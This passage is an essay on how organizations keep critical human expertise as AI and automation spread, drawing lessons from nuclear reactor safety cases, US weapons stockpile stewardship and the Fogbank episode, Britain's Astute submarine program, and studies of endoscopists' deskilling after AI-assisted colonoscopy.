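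To solve this problem, EDF needed people who understood the design well enough to work out whether a more heavily cracked core would still function in normal operation, during a fault and after an earthquake. Analyzing an old design in new conditions takes much of the same knowledge as producing a new one. Skilled operators could not do this from the control room. Engineers could find and count the cracks, but they could not tell from the count alone how many were too many. Nobody can replace the bricks in a working reactor's core, and a new reactor built to the same drawings would eventually have the same problem.

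ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) records that the regulator accepted a later safety case for both Hunterston reactors. Each could run for about six more months before EDF removed the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation*. ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) shows that the question then came up at two other stations, Heysham 2 and Torness. ONR had its own graphite specialist assess EDF's argument for those stations, so the regulator also needed people who could challenge the analysis.

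British Energy's English subsidiary was down to one graphite expert in 1999 before managers decided to spread that knowledge and enlarge the team. That decision does not by itself explain the later Hunterston analysis, because Hunterston belonged to the Scottish subsidiary. But a manager looking for savings in the 1990s could easily have thought one graphite expert was enough, and twenty years later the condition of the graphite determined whether reactors could run.

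EDF could have kept Reactor 3 safe by leaving it shut, which required only operating skill once somebody had set the 350-brick limit. EDF needed deeper knowledge to set a sensible limit in the first place, and to get the electricity back. Britain could manage without one reactor in the meantime. If a society can't manage without a function for long, people who can redesign the system that provides it have to be available before the interruption becomes intolerable.

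### Which level does a function run by AI need?

In the earlier waterworks example, the town needs an operator who can run the plant by hand if the AI that sets the chemical doses crashes. But if a factory upstream starts releasing a chemical that the plant was never designed to remove, an operator who follows the old manual procedure perfectly will still produce unsafe water. The town then needs someone who knows why the treatment works and can change it.

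The town could hire that person from outside, but its own staff would have to be intelligent customers, able to notice the problem, describe it correctly and judge the proposed solution. An organization that uses AI to run a critical function should probably keep at least this much knowledge, and enough operating skill to bring the system to a safe state.

The AI company's position would then resemble a responsible designer's, but an ordinary AI subscription falls well short of what ONR expects. ONR wants contracts that let both the operator and the regulator inspect the designer's knowledge and competence. Most AI customers could not demand that, and their supplier may withdraw a model at short notice, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

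It is also doubtful that anyone can be a full design authority for a large AI model, because its developers choose the training data and methods but often can't explain why it gives a particular answer. The town can still have a design authority for its water treatment if its engineers know what the treatment must achieve, which doses are dangerous and how to run the plant without the model.

### How well would the nuclear rules transfer?

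A regulator can check whether people follow a numerical rule. Gan and Gan contrast the nuclear rules with American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had limited ability to determine how often pilots flew manually.

But hours and drills measure skill only indirectly. Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should ensure that people keep a stated level of ability to detect errors without the machine for as long as it takes help to arrive. They propose measuring this ability with regular detection tests. The NRC's annual operating test comes closer to this than its shift requirement does, but an operator can pass a test on known faults and still miss a new one.

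The nuclear rules also rely on licensing. The NRC can keep an operator out of the control room until he has done his 40 hours. Most office workers and programmers who use AI don't need a license, so their employers would have to enforce any practice rule, often against the employers' own short-term interest.

Nuclear technology is also fairly stable. A reactor can run for decades, so it is worth building a simulator that matches it and writing a list of 27 drills. An AI product can change several times within one two-year training cycle. Drills would stay useful longer if they covered the function, such as treating water by hand, rather than a particular model's faults.

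Finally, these capabilities need funding. A power station sells enough electricity to pay for training people for events that may never happen, but British Energy still cut too deeply in some areas until an audit stopped it. A small waterworks could probably afford the shifts and an annual test, but would have to share a design authority with other towns.

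## Nuclear weapons without tests: expertise without routine practice

American nuclear weapons designers cannot check their simulations against a new explosion, because the United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since September 1992. Reactor operators, by contrast, can rehearse emergencies on a simulator that engineers have checked against a working plant. While testing continued, weapons designers proposed a device, predicted how it would behave and saw the result in Nevada. Most of today's designers have never seen a test, yet they must judge whether weapons from the Cold War would still work.

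In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994, Congress told the Department of Energy to maintain the weapons without nuclear testing. The department responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, now runs. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) explains that the country had previously replaced old warheads with newer designs but now planned to refurbish the old ones indefinitely.

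### How stewardship works

The work starts with surveillance. Each year technicians take apart a small sample of every type of weapon and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age. The military also drops or launches some weapons after technicians have replaced their nuclear parts with instruments. When surveillance reveals a change inside a weapon, someone still has to decide whether it matters.

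Designers investigate this by simulating the explosion on supercomputers. Their programs, called codes, combine established physics with values that designers adjusted to match measurements from past tests. The United States conducted more than 1,000 tests, so there is plenty of data, but most of it comes from newly made devices. Simulating a part that has aged for forty years requires extrapolating from that data.

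Experiments fill some of the gaps. *The knowledge issue* (2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, describes a facility where two accelerators x-ray mock weapon parts as explosives crush them, with another metal standing in for plutonium. In September 2025 a different Los Alamos team used a proton beam to film a plutonium sample in motion, the first such experiment at the proton facility since 2007. In Nevada, scientists compress plutonium with explosives in "subcritical" experiments, designed so that no self-sustaining chain reaction can start. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, aims 192 laser beams at a tiny fuel capsule to study fusion, the reaction that gives hydrogen bombs much of their power.

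A life-extension program replaces a weapon's worn-out parts so that it can serve another 20 to 30 years. The teams study what is feasible, choose a design, test it and prepare the factories. They then build a few weapons and take some apart to check the production process before full production begins. Even a small substitution can cause worry, since nobody can explode the finished weapon to see if the change matters. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) writes that a decision to use a new epoxy in an aging weapon could frighten its design team.

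Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, assess whether the weapons in the stockpile are safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires an explosive test. Their reports go to the president, along with a separate opinion from the military commander responsible for nuclear forces. The directors have not yet called for a test.

All of this depends on training new designers. Los Alamos runs a three-year course that is often described as a graduate program in nuclear weapons. In it, 10 to 15 staff members study for up to 20 hours a week alongside their jobs. A physicist there says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design.

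### The argument that weapons could be "uninvented"

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that expertise in designing nuclear weapons can die out because it includes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. Designers pass on this knowledge by working together, so it can disappear if one generation retires before training the next.

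Part of their evidence comes from the wartime project to build the first atomic bombs. The physicists who founded Los Alamos already understood the basic idea, and some thought turning it into a weapon would be easy. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a later version of the argument, describes an early plan for the laboratory that had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be hard. The Soviet and British programs both began by trying to reproduce an American design but had to reinvent much of it.

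MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff. The designers told them that even the best codes left out important physics, and that a prediction counted as "pretty good" if the explosion's measured energy came within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgment to know which parts of a code to trust. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found he couldn't. Manufacturing required the designers' judgment too. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

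MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for perhaps two generations, the knowledge that weapons designers gain through practice might vanish. People could still build nuclear weapons, but they would have to reinvent them rather than copy old drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified this claim by noting that later designers would at least know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. These designers could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and there might be simpler ways to make a crude weapon.

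Designers who feared a test ban had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing, so their testimony warrants some caution. But the history of the early bomb programs, which doesn't depend on their interviews, supports the same conclusion.

### The laboratories' reply

Senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos accept that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgment. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, they say that stockpile stewardship builds and tests that judgment, as explosive testing once did.

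Explosive tests gave designers limited information. A designer quoted by MacKenzie explained that a test mostly gave the combined result of everything that had happened inside the weapon, so several models could fit it, and one of them might be completely wrong in other circumstances. Designers couldn't put instruments where they most wanted measurements, because the instruments would have stopped the device from working. A smaller experiment can isolate one process and measure it more closely.

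The laser facility offers some of the best evidence for the managers' view. Simulations had predicted that it would achieve ignition, in which fusion in the capsule releases more energy than the lasers deliver, but a campaign to achieve it ended in 2012 without success. The scientists improved the capsules, the lasers and their models, and in December 2022 they got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. People who had never seen a nuclear test had tested their predictions, found them wrong, and learned enough to succeed. But correcting their mistakes took them a decade, and if they had made such a mistake about a warhead, they could not have tested the complete device to find it.

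Better computers also don't seem to have shortened designers' training much. MacKenzie's interviewees said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, which is close to the Los Alamos estimate in 2026. According to Gusterson, the new generation also has to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that spent decades in filing cabinets.

### Fogbank

In one well-documented case, the United States lost the skill to make a warhead material. The W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, contains a secret material code-named Fogbank, which NNSA's predecessors made in the 1980s. GAO found that when the W76 life-extension program began in 2000, NNSA had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the production buildings, except for a small pilot plant.

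NNSA recognized the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. It then failed to carry out much of this plan:

- The factory started about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so the people building it also lacked recent experience of construction and of applying the safety rules.
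- NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other weapons programs. It paid for more work in 2004, but less than it had planned.
- NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and computer models were not yet good enough to show that the substitute would work the same way.

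In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

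Better records might not have been enough to reproduce Fogbank. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original material contained an important impurity, and the new material came out wrong because modern cleaning methods removed the substance that produced the impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also points to an impurity, citing a Los Alamos article called "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". If the original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered, they could not have told anyone to preserve it. A worker could have failed even by following the old instructions exactly, because the ingredients were cleaner.

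The scientists did recover the skill. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said that it had resolved all the production problems and that the new material was at least as good as the original. The episode shows that a long gap in production can cause expensive problems, but not that the skill is lost permanently. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, blames the Fogbank problems on bad management and a later delay on an unrelated electrical system. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes new warheads, complains that people used Fogbank to argue for them when NNSA only needed to pay more attention to production.

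As with Fogbank, NNSA no longer made a plastic it needed to refurbish the B61 bomb. It tried to develop a better one and failed. It finished the refurbishment on time only because the military dropped an outdated requirement, cut the number of bombs by about two-thirds, and retired other bombs from which workers could salvage the original plastic. By the levels of competence described earlier, the agency could still repair the weapon but had lost part of its ability to rebuild it.

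### Practicing the whole design cycle

A team that refurbishes an old weapon by replacing aging parts starts with a design somebody else chose and tries to change as little as possible. It gets little practice at deciding what a new weapon should do, comparing very different designs, or taking one from first concept to production. A laboratory could keep every weapon in service for decades and still have nobody who has led a new design.

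Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 to deal with this problem. The law calls for the laboratories and factories to exercise all the skills needed for a nuclear weapon, from concept through design, engineering and certification to production and deployment. Experienced designers are supposed to teach younger ones by working with them, and teams can build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. The program has typically received tens of millions of dollars a year, a small fraction of the cost of refurbishing a warhead.

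Warhead design exercises can stop before anyone orders a weapon, but keeping a team ready to design new warheads makes it easier for a government to ask for them. Designers may also learn less from prototypes than from a real program, because nobody has to accept a compromise, meet a delivery date or manufacture the result for years.

Los Alamos is now getting that fuller practice with the W93, a submarine warhead that it calls the nation's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. Dominic Simone, an engineer on the project, had worked with nuclear technology in the Navy but had never designed or qualified a weapon. His team is recording the reasons for its decisions, and he expects this record to save time on the next weapon. NNSA plans to certify the W93 without an explosive test by basing its nuclear parts on designs that the country tested before 1992. The project therefore gives staff practice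 in most of the design cycle, but not in producing a radically new nuclear design.

### Renewed testing and artificial intelligence

In late October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. Brandon Williams, then the nominee to run NNSA, had told senators in April 2025 that he would not advise a return to explosive testing.

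An explosive test would help preserve some skills. Designers who have only worked with simulations could check their predictions against a real device, and the crews who prepare and measure tests could practice work that has not been done since 1992. But one test would provide little information about several types of weapon, and most of a designer's training would still come from years of smaller experiments and argument with colleagues. Other countries would probably respond with their own tests, and they might learn more than the United States, which already has data from more tests than any other country.

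The laboratories are also using AI to recover what earlier designers wrote. At Los Alamos, a tool called Terrier lets staff with the right clearance search more than two million documents by asking questions in ordinary language. The tool's developers estimate that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalog and index eighty years of weapons papers. Language models now summarize the documents and pick out keywords, and weapons experts can review both. Terrier returns results from the documents themselves, so a designer can check the source. OpenAI's models also run on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers.

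Such tools could have helped with Fogbank if somebody had written down the missing information and misfiled it, but they can't find knowledge that nobody recorded. Former test director Ron Cosimi told the magazine that knowledge used to pass "from one brain to another", and that much of it is gone. A Los Alamos team has therefore recorded more than 100 videos of staff, many close to retirement, explaining their work.

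Searching for documents is a fairly safe use of AI, since it leaves the judgment to the designer. Letting AI interpret simulation results would be riskier. MacKenzie describes how younger designers brought their interpretations to older colleagues who had been through tests, and learned from the criticism. An AI that supplied a good interpretation straight away could remove some of that practice, just as the last designers with testing experience are leaving.

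### What the money buys

Congress gave NNSA about $19 billion for weapons activities in fiscal year 2025. That is more than it costs to keep expertise alive, because the money also pays for factories, new parts and the weapons themselves. The roughly $3 billion for research, technology and engineering is a closer estimate, though it leaves out the refurbishment programs, where much of the learning happens.

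The annual assessments are weak evidence that this money has preserved competence. They record the confidence of laboratory directors, who depend largely on the judgment of their own staff. That confidence could stop matching the staff's actual competence without anyone noticing, because the laboratories no longer explode complete weapons. The laser experiments and the recovery of Fogbank are better evidence because both could have failed, and early attempts at both did.

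The B61 program's record is more mixed. Some tests of the refurbished bomb did not succeed, and reviewers at Livermore joined the Air Force in recommending more tests before production. NNSA went ahead anyway to meet its schedule. The Air Force officer who was supposed to oversee the work lacked the technical expertise to do so, according to GAO, and did not raise concerns in time. The country still had the necessary expertise, but it did little good because the officer lacked it and the reviewers could not stop production.

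Old tests could provide a more direct measure of designers' judgment. MacKenzie reports that designers would not use a new code until it predicted the results of past tests, but this is fairly easy to achieve if they have adjusted the code to match those results. A laboratory could withhold the records of some tests, give younger designers the plans for the devices and ask them to predict the results. Their errors would show how good their judgment was for similar devices, but not for parts that have aged far longer than any the country tested.

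Few civilian skills could justify $3 billion a year. The case is strongest where failure would be catastrophic, nobody can safely rehearse the real event, no other method would do, and experts take many years to train. Redesigning a damaged reactor or stopping a new pandemic might justify spending on this scale, especially if several countries shared the cost. Restarting a power grid is just as urgent, but operators can practice most of it on simulators and real equipment, so maintaining that skill should cost far less. Most towns' waterworks also need far less spending.

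The most expensive parts of stewardship are its laboratories, supercomputers and factories, and the training is cheap by comparison. Fifteen people who each study 20 hours a week use about as much time as seven or eight full-time employees. Even at $400,000 a year per full-time post, a class would cost about $3 million a year in staff time, plus its teachers. A civilian agency could copy the long apprenticeship, the rival reviewers and the practice at new designs without building a giant laser, as long as its trainees had real or simulated work on which they could be proved wrong.

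## British submarines: the time and cost of relearning a lost skill

The American weapons laboratories kept designers at work through decades without a new warhead. Britain, by contrast, let much of its ability to design and build nuclear-powered submarines lapse in the 1990s, then had to recover it during its next program, the Astute class of seven attack submarines built at Barrow-in-Furness in northwest England. Barrow lost its skills because it ran out of orders, not because machines took over the work, so the case is better evidence about relearning than about deskilling.

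### How Barrow lost the skill

*Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the American research organization RAND for Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes the loss. For three decades the Barrow shipyard had built one class of nuclear submarine after another, and experienced people moved from each to the next. When the Cold War ended, the ministry dropped an ambitious new design and started again on a cheaper one. Designers began detailed work on Astute almost 20 years after the design of the previous class, Vanguard.

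Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers went too. The yard took on simpler surface ships, which kept some people employed but divided the remaining designers among three projects. Suppliers also left the business, so parts that planners had hoped to reuse were no longer available.

The ministry was losing expertise as well. It cut its team at the yard from about 50 people to four and gave responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. It was no longer what nuclear regulators call an "intelligent customer", one with the expertise to judge a supplier's work. The contract dates from March 1997, but the scale of the problems became clear only in August 2002, when the program was more than three years late.

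In 2003 the ministry bought help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They got the design software working, produced detailed drawings, and taught the yard to fit out hull sections before joining them together. One Electric Boat employee became the project's director. The first boat joined the navy in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract.

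### How much of the cost was lost skill?

The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* puts the forecast cost of the first three boats at £3,480 million, up from an approved £2,233 million, and the first boat's delay at 58 months. The forecast cost of all seven boats rose by more than £1.9 billion, but nearly £1 billion of that came from later government decisions to slow construction. The government wanted to save money in the short term and to keep the yard from running out of work, because it had also delayed the next class of missile submarines. Some of the overrun therefore went toward avoiding a second loss of skill.

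The auditors attribute the remaining £0.9 billion or so to technical difficulties and changes in what the submarines had to do. Lost skill explains some of this, but RAND describes several other causes:

- The ministry expected new design software to save labor, but it raised costs.
- GEC Marconi agreed to a price below the ministry's own estimate, after cutting the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million.
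- The yard changed owners three times in less than five years, and the design team worked far away in Farnborough.
- The contract paid the yard for installing pipes and cables, so workers installed them before the design was finished and later had to rip them out.

These causes are hard to separate from lost skill. Planners expected only four of the submarine's 13 major systems to need a new design, but ten were new or heavily modified. More experienced people might have caught that mistake and doubted the price. So £0.9 billion is a rough upper limit on what the lost skill cost, and the true figure could be much lower. Costs also kept rising long after the yard had regained its experience. Defense News' *Nuclear sub, combat vehicle gun attributed to high project costs in UK* reports that the cost of the last four boats rose by £516 million in 2017.

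Keeping the designers would have been fairly cheap. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the ministry to retain a core of designers and engineers when work was scarce. It put the minimum at about 200 people, with about two dozen each in fields such as marine engineering and only a few in others. Between programs these people could improve the Astute design, draw up concepts for later submarines, or work with the United States.

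Assuming each person cost £100,000 a year, keeping the core through a ten-year gap would have cost £200 million. The core would have paid for itself by preventing a little over a fifth of that £0.9 billion, but it would not have preserved the welders or the suppliers. The 2011 study criticizes the failure to allow for the time and money needed to rebuild the skills afterwards. It doesn't conclude that Britain should necessarily have avoided the gap.

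### When relearning takes too long

A country can rely on paying to relearn a lost skill only if it can wait. A critical skill is worth keeping when relearning it would take longer than the country can go without it and nothing else can fill the gap. Relearning time has to include the time it takes to notice the loss and find teachers. At Barrow, more than five years passed between the contract and the discovery of how badly the work was going, and help came the following year.

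Office workers can lose a skill unnoticed in the same way. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and co-authors published a study of a firm that withdrew software its accountants had come to depend on. Frimpong (2026) cites it in *AI Debris* to argue that switching a system off does not by itself restore human ability. The organization may be short of skilled staff and unwritten know-how, and people may have lost confidence in their own judgment. One firm's experience can't show how common this is. An accounting firm also recovers more easily than a shipyard, because other firms employ people who can do the work and textbooks explain much of it.

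Suppose accountants have forgotten how to calculate by hand how much value a company's machines lose each year. If they can relearn this in two weeks and the annual accounts are due in two months, the skill fails the test, so the firm doesn't need to pay for regular practice. But if the payroll software fails on Wednesday and wages are due on Friday, somebody must already know another way to pay people.

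Restarting a power grid is clearly a skill that people must keep, because a country without electricity faces serious harm within days, and nobody could train a team of operators from scratch in that time.

Submarine design is harder to judge. Relearning took years, but Britain still had older attack submarines, so the navy could keep operating when Astute was late. The National Audit Office warned that the later delays would mean running old boats past their planned retirement dates, working the new ones harder, or cutting back on operations. A country can therefore tolerate less interruption as its equipment ages. If it could wait ten years for a new submarine when its fleet was young, it may be able to wait only two when the fleet is worn out.

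### How large a reserve?

An organization with just enough skill on the day of a failure may still fall short later, because people can lose skill or leave before new trainees are ready. Gan and Gan, whose model of automated checkers appeared earlier, calculate how much extra capability it needs. They assume that the organization needs a capability of 1, loses 10 percent of its capability each period, and gets no help from new training until four periods after the interruption begins. Existing staff must cover the first four decisions alone.

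| Time of decision | Capability if the organization starts with 1 | Capability if it starts with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the interruption | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organization that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general:

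starting stock = required capability ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods before training helps − 1)

If capability depended only on the number of equally skilled people, an organization that needed 100 would have to start with 138. If it lost 20 percent of them per period, it would have to start with 1.95 times the number it needed. With a 10 percent loss and eight periods before training helps, it would have to start with 2.09 times that number. The 10 percent figure and the length of a period are hypothetical, so an organization would have to measure its own.

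An organization can start with less capability if it already has trainees on the way. If they add 0.2 to capability two periods into the interruption, a starting stock of 1.125 is enough. The organization also needs less if outside help arrives early, the interruption is short, or the work can safely wait.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that people keep losing skill during the interruption. When AI fails and staff take over, they practise every day, and their skill may well improve. Gan and Gan accept that this would shrink the reserve. Their calculation fits better when experienced people are retiring, or when the work has stopped, as submarine design did in Britain.

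### Can a loss be irreversible?

Barrow recovered, as did the American makers of Fogbank. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that some losses caused by AI could be practically irreversible. Their model tracks human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first part, people learn at a rate that depends on α, but only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε accounts for education, which lets people with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a separate equation, they delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are.

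In simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability is below 0.80, on a scale where 1 is expert human performance. Human capability drops to 0.594 when the AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.162 when it reaches 0.90. Park and colleagues call this an enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves people much worse at the task. Requiring people to do a fifth of the work without AI nearly doubles their capability in the simulations, from 0.159 to 0.305, but that is still low.

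The threshold of about 0.85 is a hypothesis. It follows from the equations chosen for the model, and no study has observed it. The model was fitted to evidence on how fast people lose skills, but by the paper's own account, this evidence does not support the model's prediction of a sudden collapse.

The claim about irreversibility is weaker still. According to the paper, a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. But in the paper's model, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 raised recovery time only from 28 to 77.8 time units. Learning starts slowly and then speeds up as skill returns, so even a very low starting point doesn't make recovery impossible. Recovery would take centuries only if people learned extremely slowly. The paper's estimate of learning speed comes from comparing school mathematics scores with internet use in 15 countries, which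 is poor evidence of how fast a shipyard or hospital could retrain its staff.

In the model, training programs, written records and apprenticeships keep ε up, which makes recovery faster. A society could therefore let most people lose a skill while preserving the means to teach it again. The loss would be permanent only if the teachers, useful records and working examples all disappeared, and even then people might reinvent the skill.

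### Tutors, records and foreign experts

Better teaching could shorten relearning enough to change which skills a country needs to keep. An AI tutor might have helped Barrow's designers learn their new software, and it could work with every trainee at once. But if people need to relearn a skill because AI has failed, the tutor may have failed too. If they are relearning it because they no longer trust the AI's answers, a tutor built on the same model could teach them the same mistakes. Even with a good tutor, trainees also need equipment and time to practice.

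Records don't depend on an AI supplier, and paper copies can be read without electricity. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends documenting the good and bad lessons from each submarine program, along with their circumstances, because a lesson from one program may not apply to the next. But records leave out tacit knowledge, as the weapons laboratories found. Barrow's craftsmen had built earlier submarines from drawings with little detail, using their experience to work out how to build them. An archive of those drawings would have preserved the submarine's shape but little of how to build it.

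Foreign experts can pass on that kind of knowledge, as Electric Boat's staff did. Britain could hire them because the American government agreed, the company had people to spare, and those people had kept designing submarines. An export ban or a war could remove the first two conditions. The third depends on continuing design work, and RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) warned that American skills might also erode without it. The report suggested starting the next submarine early and stretching out its design.

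A country that loses a skill to AI may find it harder to get foreign help than Britain did. Britain's submarine gap came from its own decisions, so its closest ally still had working designers. If companies everywhere adopt similar AI tools at about the same time, their experts may lose the same skills, and a country that needs teachers may find that its allies need them too.

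## Colonoscopy and the clinical skills doctors should keep

Barrow's designers lost their skill because the work stopped, but doctors who use AI keep treating patients, so it is less obvious why they would lose theirs. The best-known evidence that they might comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. AI software can analyze the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

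### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centers introduced the software with those from the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations after the change to give doctors time to get used to it.

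The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found one in about 184 of the 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size is uncertain. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

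Detection rates fell at all four centers, but they fell most at the two with the highest starting rates, which can happen simply because an unusually good period has ended. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

### What the Polish design cannot show

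The study had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. Its search found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study.

One objection is that the doctors were busier in the second period, when the centers did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The count excludes the screening work that stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the count did. But patients from the waiting list may have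 differed from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether anyone was hurrying.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas or cancers in 25.3 percent of patients, below the unassisted rate before the AI arrived. The doctors may have become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The difference was also small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials may have performed worse than usual whenever the AI was off.

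Even if AI did cause the drop, it may not have taken away any skill. The doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten what a polyp looks like in three months. They may instead have grown less attentive. The researchers suspect that doctors who come to rely on AI are less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Inattention is just as bad for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it needs a different remedy. More practice can restore a lost skill, but these doctors were already getting plenty of it.

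### The Norwegian study

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Each doctor did one series of examinations before using AI, a second with it and a third after giving it up. Together they did 5,013 examinations. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

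| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted examinations | 795 before AI, 648 after it arrived | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| AI use during the second measurement | On other days | None |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 millimeters |
| Experienced doctors' rate | 28.4 percent, then 22.4 | 28.3 percent, then 27.2 |
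| Less experienced doctors' rate | Not studied | 31.9 percent, then 36.3 |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. With AI switched on, the less experienced doctors' rate rose to 39.5 percent, but the experienced doctors' rate did not rise. Once the AI was gone, six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

These results don't refute the Polish ones. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians extends to a drop of roughly five percentage points, close to the six in Poland. The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters, so it would not have detected a loss confined to smaller ones. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The less experienced group was also about 17 months further into the study by then, so ordinary learning could have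 hidden some harm from the AI.

The studies differ most in when the researchers measured performance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. If so, both studies could be right. Doctors might recover their skills if their hospital lost its AI for good, but during an outage of one afternoon they would still expect its help, as the Polish doctors did.

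Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so the result is hard to interpret. On balance, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about how experts perform on days without AI, but little reason to think that AI permanently destroys their skill.

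### Trainees who start with AI

Every doctor in the Polish and Norwegian studies had done at least 100 colonoscopies, so neither study shows what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

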